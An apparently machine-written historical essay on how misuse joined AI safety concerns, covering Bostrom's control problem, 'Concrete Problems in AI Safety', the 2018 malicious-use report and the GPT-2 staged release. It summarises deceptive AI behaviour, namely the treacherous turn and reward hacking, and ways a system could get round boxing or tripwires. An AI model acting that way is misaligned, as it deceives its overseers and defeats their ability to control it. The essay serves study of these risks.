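# How misuse entered the AI safety agenda, 2018–2023

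## What AI safety meant before 2018

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People in the field sort this harm by its source. An accident is unintended harm from an AI system whose objective, training or design was faulty, as when a delivery robot runs down a pedestrian because its designers rewarded it only for speed. Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Someone who steers the same robot into a crowd on purpose is misusing it, even if the robot works perfectly.

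Around 2016, most people who used the phrase "AI safety" had accidents in mind. By the end of 2023, the leading AI laboratories and several governments also treated misuse as a central safety problem, especially in biology and cyberattacks. A long report on the malicious use of AI appeared in 2018, near the start of that change. A well-known book on AI risk had already raised the idea in 2014, and a large funder had listed misuse as a category of risk by 2016, though few people were working on it.

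### The control problem

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considered what would happen if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre concerned with threats to humanity's survival. He worried that programmers would specify such a machine's goal badly and that the machine would pursue it anyway, causing harm that nobody intended. A machine programmed to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one programmed to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the planet into paperclips. The machine might understand that nobody had meant this and carry on regardless, because its goal was the one in the code.

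Bostrom called the task of preventing such outcomes the control problem, and he described it using a standard idea from economics, the principal–agent problem. This arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf, and the agent may have other aims. Bostrom found two such problems in a project to build a superintelligence: the developers may not act in the interest of the sponsor who hires them, and the system they build may not act in the interest of the project. He first used "control problem" for both, but a few paragraphs later he used it only for the problem between the project and its system, which is the subject of nearly all of his chapter.

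Bostrom saw the sponsor's trouble with its developers as an ordinary problem. Employers already guard against disloyal staff with background checks, version control and independent auditors, but these take time and money, and a project in a close race may skimp on them. In an endnote he imagined a technician, Dr. T. R. Eason, who slips into an office at night and changes the system's goal from "serve humanity" to "serve Dr. T. R. Eason". This is misuse by an insider, which the book treats as a management problem.

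Bostrom thought that controlling the system itself would take new techniques, because the usual way of testing a machine would fail. Engineers test a product on a small scale and release it once it behaves well. A superintelligent system with a bad goal would have a reason to behave well during the trial and wait until nobody could stop it, a manoeuvre he called the treacherous turn. Its makers would therefore need a working safeguard before the system became superintelligent. Bostrom divided the possible safeguards into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do.

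| Family | Method | How it works | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confine the system so that it can affect the world only through restricted channels | The system might persuade or trick its human gatekeepers |
| Capability control | Incentive methods | Arrange surroundings or rewards so that cooperation serves the system's own goals | Sanctions cannot restrain a system that has outgrown every rival |
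| Capability control | Stunting | Limit its hardware, its faculties or its information | Too little leaves the danger, and too much leaves a useless program |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Run diagnostic tests and shut the system down at signs of dangerous activity | Worthless if impatient managers just switch it back on |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write out the rules or values that the system is to follow | Human values may defy exact statement in code |
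| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give the system modest goals that limit the scope of its activities | Someone still has to define a "small" impact correctly |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Specify a process for working out the right values, and have the system adopt the result | Promising, since the system does much of the hard thinking |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start with an agent whose motives are acceptable, such as a human being, and raise its intelligence | The motives may not survive, and an AI built from nothing has none to start from |

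He expected a project to combine several of these, and he regarded boxing, stunting and tripwires mainly as supplements, since a strong enough system might get around them. Throughout, he judged success by whether the system serves the people who run the project.

### An obedient system and its operator

Bostrom saw that this leaves a danger, and he took it up in the following chapter, where he compared several designs. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue a broad, long-range aim. The oracle looks the safest, because its makers can box it and give it modest goals. But an oracle that works exactly as intended gives immense power to whoever asks the questions. He warned that the operator might hold that power illegitimately or use it against the common good, and might also be unwise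 or become corrupt. Genies have the same drawback.

One of the two ways out he mentioned was for an oracle's builders to make it refuse to answer whenever it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences, as defined by some rough criteria. He gave this idea one sentence in the main discussion and listed it in a table as an option for both oracles and genies, but he did not work out the criteria. It is an early sketch of a safeguard that laboratories later built into products.

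The more radical option was to remove the operator by building a sovereign, an AI that acts without waiting for commands. A sovereign could pursue an aim that favours no person or group, such as whatever is fairest, and resist anyone who tried to redirect it. But its makers cannot box it, most other kinds of capability control also fail, and they have to get its motives right the first time. Because the design that best protects against the machine does the least to protect against its owner, Bostrom concluded that it was hard to rank the designs by safety.

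His next chapter begins with the general point that if one superintelligence came to dominate the world, the result would depend on whether its makers had solved the control problem and, to the extent that they had, on what they wanted. If they had solved it completely, their intentions would be the remaining concern.

The book offers less on how to secure good intentions. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, highlighted its "common good principle", which holds that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit, guided by widely shared ideals. He admired the book and considered its analysis of technical safety a significant contribution, but found the chapters on society "fairly abstract". They did not explain, for instance, how to get competing AI companies to invest in one another. Brundage later led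 the work on the 2018 report.

Some early readers also wanted more on misuse. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, ran a weekly online reading group on the book. In the comments on *Superintelligence 13* (2014), her summary of the capability control methods, a political scientist objected that the other participants often wrote "we" and seemed to assume that all AI designers would behave in similar and benign ways, when rogue states could hire engineers too. Under *Superintelligence 15*, which deals with oracles and genies, the writer Clay Farris Naff imagined first an aggressive narcissist and then a religious fundamentalist in charge of an oracle. He took this as an argument for giving the machine some autonomy, including the ability to refuse a genocidal command. There is no sign that these forum comments changed anyone's research, but the objection evidently came easily to people trained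 in other fields.

### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

In 2016, six machine learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley moved the discussion of AI safety closer to the systems in their own laboratories. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to needless speculation. They wanted problems on which people could run experiments straight away.

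"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from a machine learning system when its designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make some other implementation error. Its running example, a robot that cleans offices, illustrated two problems caused by a faulty objective. The robot might knock over a vase because going straight through is quicker, which the paper called a negative side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, which is called reward hacking.

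Other faults can appear even when the designers know what they want. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but its owner cannot check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional supervision. While learning, it may try a wet mop on an electrical socket. Habits that are harmless in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. In all five cases, the robot's owner only wants a clean office and intends no harm.

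In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," Amodei and colleagues noted in a parenthesis that people often called reducing accident risk "AI safety" in public discussions. They were reporting other people's usage, but they also used the phrase in the title of a paper almost entirely about accidents.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentions misuse near the end, under the name "abuse". Abuse is one of six entries in a list headed "Related Problems in Safety", along with privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy. Since security and abuse both involve an adversary, Amodei and colleagues added a footnote to separate them. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recognition program. Abuse concerns attacks by a system that an adversary controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website.

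The heading implies that abuse was a kind of safety problem, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that research on all six topics had "both urgency and great promise", but left that research to others. It cited six works on security and only one on abuse, a 2015 open letter about autonomous weapons. A short list in a paper about something else is weak evidence about a whole field, but it is consistent with what the paper's first author had told a funder the year before.

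### A funder's two headings

In 2015, staff at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, looked into advanced AI as a possible field for grants. Dario Amodei, then at Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley, was one of its scientific advisers. The resulting report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, named "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" in its opening summary. It warned that people might turn the technology into a weapon or a tool of social control, or that someone might create a very powerful agent whose values conflicted with humanity's interests. The staff also recommended Bostrom's book, which they described as focusing on "a particular kind of accident risk".

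"Peace, security, and privacy" described how states or hostile actors might use AI. Governments could use machine learning to search vast surveillance records. Cyberattacks could become a military or terrorist threat, especially as more everyday devices went online. An advanced system might even manage a country's military strategy, and nuclear deterrence could become less stable if one nation merely expected another to build such a system first. Amodei suggested to the staff that such uses of AI by governments and other organisations might be among the most serious and least studied risks, and among the hardest to address.

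The deterrence example does not fit the word "misuse" well, because two governments could each act with care and still end up in a more dangerous standoff. Later writers call this structural risk, meaning harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and competition, with no single careless or malicious actor. In 2015 it still appeared in the same section as surveillance and cyberattack.

Drawing again on Amodei, who reviewed the section, Open Philanthropy reported that the most active organisations, such as FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, had not made misuse scenarios a major focus. Each of the two had a budget of about a million dollars a year. Open Philanthropy added that the risks from misuse seemed potentially as important as loss of control. Its judgement about the two institutes is limited evidence, because it rests on conversation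 with one adviser in what the staff called a shallow investigation. However, the write-up also emphasises loss of control, giving seven considerations in support of taking it seriously and three examples of weaponisation or social control.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. His post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which reused the title of the 2015 write-up, turned the distinction into headings for "misuse risks", "accident risks" and "other risks". Karnofsky added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that June, but his post came out before the paper, so the split did not originate there.

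In his account of misuse, AI might speed up the development of another enormously powerful technology, which could then fall into the hands of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". Accidents would come from goal-directed systems that behaved unexpectedly, either because programmers had specified something other than what they meant or because the system failed to notice that its circumstances had changed. The remaining category covered harm from the widespread use of AI that nobody could trace to a particular accident or misuse, such as the loss of jobs to automation.

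Karnofsky was writing about future AI that might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within twenty years, and he did not think the risks applied to the AI systems of the time. He also warned that misuse should not dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it should for other powerful technologies.

He also suggested different kinds of work under the two headings. For accidents, he could list technical problems that researchers might start on at once, such as how to stop a learning system from tampering with its own reward signal. For misuse, he wanted institutions with policy expertise to think through how governments, companies and researchers should act in various scenarios, perhaps beginning with surveillance and drones.

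A year later, the first kind of work was growing much faster. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the subject, used a slightly different division. Misalignment risks arise when AI systems do not reliably do what their operators want. Strategic risks arise from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to the prospect of advanced AI. Dewey placed misuse among the strategic risks, such as when a government or company gains a strong lead and uses it against most people's interests. He thought his audience, the effective altruism community, had historically paid less attention to strategic risks.

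He reported large grants for work on misalignment to research groups in Berkeley and Montreal, along with workshops for academics and a planned fellowship for doctoral students. But he said of strategic risks that "we're not really sure how to build this field". The field needed people who understood geopolitics and the history of technology as well as machine learning, and no academic discipline seemed to train them. Open Philanthropy was funding FHI and making a few experimental grants to see who would be productive.

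The distinction between misuse and accident was in print by 2015, and a major funder was using it to plan its work well before the 2018 report appeared. There was not yet a research programme on particular attackers and methods, nor were there safeguards or rules for systems that the public could use.

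## The 2018 report on malicious use

A research programme of that kind began to form in February 2017, when 36 people met in Oxford for a two-day workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage, who had moved to FHI, ran it with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that also studies threats to humanity. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group stayed for a second day, agreed that someone should write a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and feasible.

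A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the result, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm, and what others could do about it. Jessica Cussins counted 26 authors from 14 institutions in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (2018), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had helped fund the report.

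Eleven of the 26 authors worked at FHI or CSER, and three at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. The others included weapons analysts from the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), two malware researchers from the security company Endgame, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Several had already taken part in the debate about accidents. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who was at OpenAI, had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei had also told Open Philanthropy that misuse was neglected.

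The subject had already come up in a congressional hearing, at a White House workshop and in a report from the Department of Homeland Security. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), from Harvard's Belfer Center, discussed many of the same topics with more attention to American security, and Allen later joined the 2018 group. Allen and Chan had also looked for lessons in older dual-use technologies, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. Brundage told the German broadcaster DW, in *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI*, that there was nonetheless "a gap in the literature". Earlier writers had examined particular dangers, such as an enemy seizing control of autonomous weapons, but nobody had analysed AI and malicious intent as a whole.

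### What counted as malicious use

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They judged harm from the victim's point of view, so the definition covers a government that spies on dissidents, even if its officials think they are keeping order. It also covers attacks on someone else's AI system, such as tricking a driverless car into crashing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had classed such attacks under "security", separately from "abuse".

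"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It left out indirect harm, such as unrest caused by mass unemployment. It also left out what later writers call structural risk, such as competing groups cutting corners on safety or conflicts escalating because autonomous weapons act so fast. The report described these threats as real and urgent but beyond its scope.

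They also distinguished their subject, intentional harm, from AI safety, which they described as the effort to make AI systems reliably achieve what their designers and users intend, without unintended harm. In *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, Haydn Belfield, one of the CSER authors, used "AI safety" for reducing the risk of accidents and "AI security" for reducing the risk of malicious use.

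The report gave misuse a research agenda but treated it as related to AI safety rather than part of it. OpenAI's announcement, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), which Amodei wrote with two others, brought the two slightly closer. It likened the report's concrete scenarios to the laboratory's "work on concrete problems in AI safety".

### From properties of AI to threats

The central argument starts from six properties of AI and asks what each would do for an attacker.

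| Property | Example from the report | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives | Researchers cannot simply avoid all work that others might turn to harm |
| Efficiency and scalability | One trained face recognition system can watch many cameras for far less than human analysts cost | More people can afford an attack, and each can repeat it more often |
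| Performance beyond human ability | Software can imitate a particular person's voice | Attacks become possible that no human could carry out unaided |
| Anonymity and psychological distance | An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be present or see the victim | More people are willing to attack, and investigators find it harder to identify them |
| Rapid diffusion | Researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks | The means of attack spread widely |
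| Unresolved vulnerabilities | A few altered pixels can make a system misread a stop sign | Defenders who adopt AI give attackers something new to exploit |

Brundage and colleagues concluded that, without adequate defences, progress in AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change what a typical attack looks like. They expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. They counted flaws in the goals that designers give autonomous systems among these weaknesses, citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on AI accidents.

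The report's best example of an expanding threat is spear phishing. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same deceptive message to a huge number of people, hoping a few will give away a password or money. Hardly anyone falls for it, but the messages cost almost nothing, so sending enough of them is profitable. A spear phisher writes to one person, and has to choose a target worth the trouble, study that person's friends and colleagues, and write something one of them might plausibly have sent. These messages work much better, but each one takes skilled labour, so nobody can send them in bulk.

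Suppose that preparing one such message takes an hour of work worth $50, and that one message in ten brings in $200. The average return is $20, so the attacker loses an average of $30 per message. If software can prepare an equally good message for $1, the attacker makes an average of $19 per message and can profit by sending thousands. The attacker no longer has to sacrifice quality to send more messages. People with modest savings become worth attacking, and the attacker may not need to speak their language.

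There was already some evidence that automated phishing could work. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets tailored to a user's interests, each with a link that an attacker could have made malicious, and a high proportion of users clicked on it. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which had probably taken a great deal of work. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They added that such attacks might be hard to identify, since a successful phishing campaign does not show whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

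*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* applied the same reasoning to physical attacks. Precise strikes from a distance had once required cruise missiles, which only some countries could afford. The Islamic State and Hamas were now using human-piloted drones, and autonomy would let one person direct many drones at once. In one of the report's short fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot enters a German ministry with the ministry's own robots, cleans alongside them, and explodes when it recognises the finance minister.

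*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that attackers would gain an advantage over defenders in physical security. Drones and free software for navigation and face detection were spreading widely, while radar, nets and lasers were expensive and protected only a few sites, such as airports. Controls on hardware could still limit misuse, because one company, DJI, held about 70% of the consumer drone market.

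In politics, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned of forged video and personalised propaganda in democracies, and of surveillance in authoritarian states. Such states could already collect data on most of their citizens, but many could not afford the analysts to use it. AI would cut that cost. Forgeries could do damage even when nobody believed them, because politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as fake. While the report was being written, "deepfakes", videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, began to appear in large numbers on Reddit, mostly in pornography.

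Brundage and colleagues did not predict whether attackers or defenders would win in the end. They thought defence would probably succeed where the solution was visible and suited the interests of those who had to adopt it, as with spam filters. Protecting people from manipulation looked much harder than protecting computers from intrusion.

The report's conclusion looks briefly beyond its five-year horizon. It notes that much had been published about accidents with highly capable AI, but adds that such systems might also have a "just add your own goals" property, so that anyone who stole or built one could direct it at will. This is close to Bostrom's worry about the operator of an obedient oracle, except that Bostrom's operator controls a single dominant machine, while the report's concern is that many people might get hold of such systems.

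### Recommendations and openness

The four recommendations are general, and Brundage and colleagues said they mainly wanted to draw attention to subjects for further study. They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers. They asked researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application. They also wanted the field to borrow good practice from computer security and to include more kinds of people in the discussion, from national security experts to the general public.

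The requests to policymakers and researchers came from a fear that each group's reaction to misuse would make the other's worse. People at the workshop thought that politicians who did not understand AI might pass bad laws, and that researchers might keep quiet about misuse in case it damaged the field's reputation and provoked such laws. The group therefore told policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits justified it. The practice they most wanted to import from computer security was red teaming, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems to find the weaknesses first.

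The proposals about openness were more controversial. Machine learning researchers normally published their results freely, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues praised this practice but pointed out that it also gives attackers new tools, and they suggested studying three alternatives.

Under pre-publication risk assessment, researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available, and decide how much to release. They could describe a result in general terms, outline the algorithm, or release the full code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less they released, the more skill and computing power an imitator would need, but withholding details would also slow down honest researchers. The group's example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full was software that can copy anyone's voice.

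Under central access licensing, customers would use a capability through a provider's computers without receiving the underlying code. The provider could limit how fast they used it, which would make mass phishing less economical, and could forbid malicious use in its terms. Companies already sold image recognition this way, and OpenAI did the same with its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The report also noted drawbacks. A customer might reconstruct the model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, and the provider or a member of its staff might misuse it. Some workshop participants considered this concentration of power the biggest threat.

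The last proposal was selective sharing, in which laboratories would pass hazardous results only to organisations that met certain conditions, such as good security or a willingness to accept inspections. If these organisations examined a result and found no harm in it, they would publish it.

A company that wants to keep a discovery from its rivals can claim to be protecting the public. Brundage and colleagues therefore warned that misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than the danger required, for instance where the real motive was competition. They proposed that anyone who withheld research explain why publicly, so that others could judge the reasons. This is a weak check because outsiders cannot see the research. In its own announcement, OpenAI listed risk assessment and selective sharing as possible solutions but left out central access and the warning about competition.

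Allan Dafoe, one of the report's 26 authors, later questioned how much AI could learn from computer security on this point. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the debate about publishing AI research had imported its ideas from an older one about software flaws. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. They argued that whether this holds for AI depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. Nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice the way a company can usually patch a faulty program within weeks. They concluded that AI needed its own publication policy, drawing on a wider range of fields.

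### The part played by biology

Brundage and colleagues discussed biological engineering only as an older dual-use technology. They listed it with chemicals, cryptography and nuclear technology, as fields with a long history of rules and customs that AI researchers could study. The report has no section on biological attack, and none of its scenarios involves a disease.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* drew on the history of biology several times. Assessing risks before publication was already normal in biotechnology. Biologists had also argued openly about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat, and the report presented this as the kind of debate that AI needed. It also cited the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where leading biologists promoted a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA and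 started research into ways of containing the organisms.

The report probably left out biology because of its five-year limit. The AI of 2017 could label photographs and beat champions at Go, but it could not guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. The workshop had some relevant expertise, since its participants included a member of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction, and in 2016 Karnofsky had already imagined AI speeding up the development of some other dangerous technology. Biology came to be treated as a threat in its own right only in the debates of 2022 and 2023.

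### Reception

According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's web page on the report, hundreds of news outlets covered the launch of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Centre began within FHI and so had an interest in the report's success. Its page also includes praise from a British minister, an Australian general and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

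Journalists liked that the threats were ordinary. In *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, Jonathan Vanian (2018) told Fortune readers that the group was worried about practical matters such as automated hacking, not about robots taking over the world. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, Tom Simonite (2018) concluded in Wired that people in the field should pay more attention to the moral burdens of their work. Some coverage went further than the report. DW said the group had recommended regulating AI as a dual-use technology, but the report asked researchers to keep dual use in mind and urged regulators to be cautious.

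The most substantial early criticism came from Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge. In a statement to Gizmodo, published in *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*, he accused the group of overstating the risks. He said criminals were already using simple machine learning, but they succeeded because organisations neglected basic security, and the software was only an "auxiliary accelerator". He added that defenders had AI as well. Because AI usually takes expensive long-term investment, which criminal hackers cannot afford, he expected no substantial new digital risk for at least five years, the same period the report's forecast covered.

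Belfield later listed signs of the report's influence. A House of Lords committee had featured it in an inquiry into AI, and he and his colleagues had advised several governments and companies. He also mentioned that OpenAI had withheld full details of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about synthetic media, although he did not claim that the report had caused this.

### The forecasts after five years

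The scenarios were illustrations, and Brundage and colleagues warned that some might not be possible within five years. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gave a longer period, "the coming decade". But the report also states some expectations that can be checked, and its five-year period ended in February 2023.

The report correctly described how AI could help with phishing, but its forecast was too early. In 2021 a team from Singapore's Government Technology Agency reported at the Black Hat security conference that some 200 colleagues in a test had clicked more often on messages composed with the help of GPT-3 than on messages written by people. Cheap, fluent text became available to the general public only when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before the report's five-year forecast period ended. By then there was still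 little public evidence of criminals using AI to tailor messages on a large scale, so Kolochenko had been closer to right about phishing up to that point.

His reasoning about cost held up less well. Criminals did not have to build a language model, because they could use one that a laboratory had paid for. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing message. In one group, AI tools researched people online and wrote to them without human help, and about 54% clicked the link. The click rate was the same for messages from human experts, 56% for AI messages that a person had helped with, and 12% for generic messages. The 2018 argument predicts almost exactly this result, since the software matched the quality of skilled work without the labour. The experiment was small and used volunteers, and it does not show how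 much criminals gain in practice.

Real cases followed. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were using text messages and AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials, with the aim of getting into the accounts of other officials and their contacts. The share of all phishing that depends on AI remains hard to establish, for the reason given in 2018. (The forecasts about automated hacking have a fuller record, which belongs with the later history of cyberattack.)

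The report's drone forecasts came true mainly where they did not depend on AI. Belfield pointed to two incidents in 2018. British police failed for several days to deal with a drone at Gatwick airport, and Venezuela's government claimed that someone had tried to kill the president with drones. Belfield thought the Venezuelan claim was probably propaganda, but in 2019 CNN interviewed a man who said he had helped to organise the attack. In November 2021 a drone carrying explosives struck the home of Iraq's prime minister, who survived. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, small drones became a standard weapon on both sides of the war, and most of them still had human pilots.

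Brundage and colleagues had observed that an attacker cannot steer a machine by radio if the defender jams the signal, so the machine must steer itself. This happened in the war in Ukraine, where by 2025 some drones could follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight after jamming had cut the link. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. The operation confirmed how much damage cheap drones can do at long range, but an experienced state agency had planned it for more than a year. The report's most alarming examples were autonomous swarms and drones that hunt people by face, and there is no clear public case up to 2025 of a terrorist group using either.

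The political forecasts have a mixed record. Forged video of national leaders appeared within the five years. In March 2022 a fake video online showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, but it was crude and he quickly rebutted it. Voices were easier to copy. In January 2024 a political consultant commissioned telephone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters, in which an imitation of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

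It is unclear whether such fakes change many votes. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute who followed the 2024 elections found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably altered a result, although their data was limited. The 2018 report had likewise said it was unclear how far political bots succeeded in shaping opinion.

Surveillance similar to what "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted for the next five years was already in use when the report came out, on about 20 February 2018. In one of its scenarios, a man named Avinash writes angry posts about his government and buys some smoke bombs for a protest, and the police arrest him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. Six days after the report came out, Human Rights Watch described a policing system in Xinjiang, in western China, that combined data from cameras,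 checkpoints and other sources to pick out people it rated as potential threats. The police detained some of them and sent them to "political education" camps.

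## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

The 2018 report had suggested that laboratories might sometimes publish less than they know. In April 2018, within two months of the report, OpenAI adopted a charter. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", and that sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter was mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the first model it held back under this policy, GPT-2, was much less capable.

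### What OpenAI withheld

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in *Better language models and their implications*. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could write a page, one word at a time. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

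OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. These harms overlap heavily with the digital and political threats in the 2018 report. Dario Amodei, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had helped write that report, also helped write the announcement. Brundage had joined OpenAI by then.

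OpenAI called its decision to withhold the larger versions an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build a similar model, but hoped that withholding its own would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do. It promised to return to the subject in six months, but did not announce a plan to release the larger versions until May, when it said it would use "staged release", publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects after each step.

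| Month in 2019 | Version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the social effects of language models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

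(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.)

OpenAI argued for the May release on the grounds that the second version was much less risky than the full model and that many others could already train one as good as the second version. It had also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much human help that took, and how soon someone else might publish an equivalent.

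During the staged release, OpenAI gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, which resembles the "selective sharing" proposed in 2018. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) lists the main terms. These partners could use the model only for agreed research. They had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

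The partners' studies were therefore not fully independent of the laboratory whose decision they informed. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford raised a related problem in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Outsiders who audit a model during a staged release may seem to risk losing access if they report unflattering findings. The Stanford group suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

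### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. Their first test used only the few most readable stories from each batch. Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, they did so about 75% of the time, much the same as for real New York Times articles.

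Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor, because a propagandist who wants thousands of articles will not read them all. OpenAI had each of the three versions write 300 stories, starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added up the three answers and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

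The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said this small gain had made it more willing to do so.

The free-text answers were perhaps more worrying than the scores. Solaiman and colleagues reported that many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. One reader did object that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written the text.

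The second test included no human-written article for comparison and covered a single news event, so it cannot show how close GPT-2's writing came to a journalist's. It also measured whether people found a story credible, not whether it changed their opinions. OpenAI used the scores to compare the full model with one it had already published. With that approach, a long series of small steps can pass even if the total change is large, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

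### Could extremists use it?

The second partner was a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected four sets of texts: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and works by Marxist-Leninists and other revolutionaries. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on each set, meaning they continued its training on a small, specialised body of text.

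The researchers gave each of the four models the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and let it continue. They used the last sentence of each passage as the opening for the next, then joined four passages into one text. Each model produced about 50 texts this way. Because there is no agreed measure of ideology, the researchers looked at which words were distinctive of each model and whether software could sort the texts by topic. The models had quickly learned the vocabulary of their sources, and most of the texts fell into recognisable groups.

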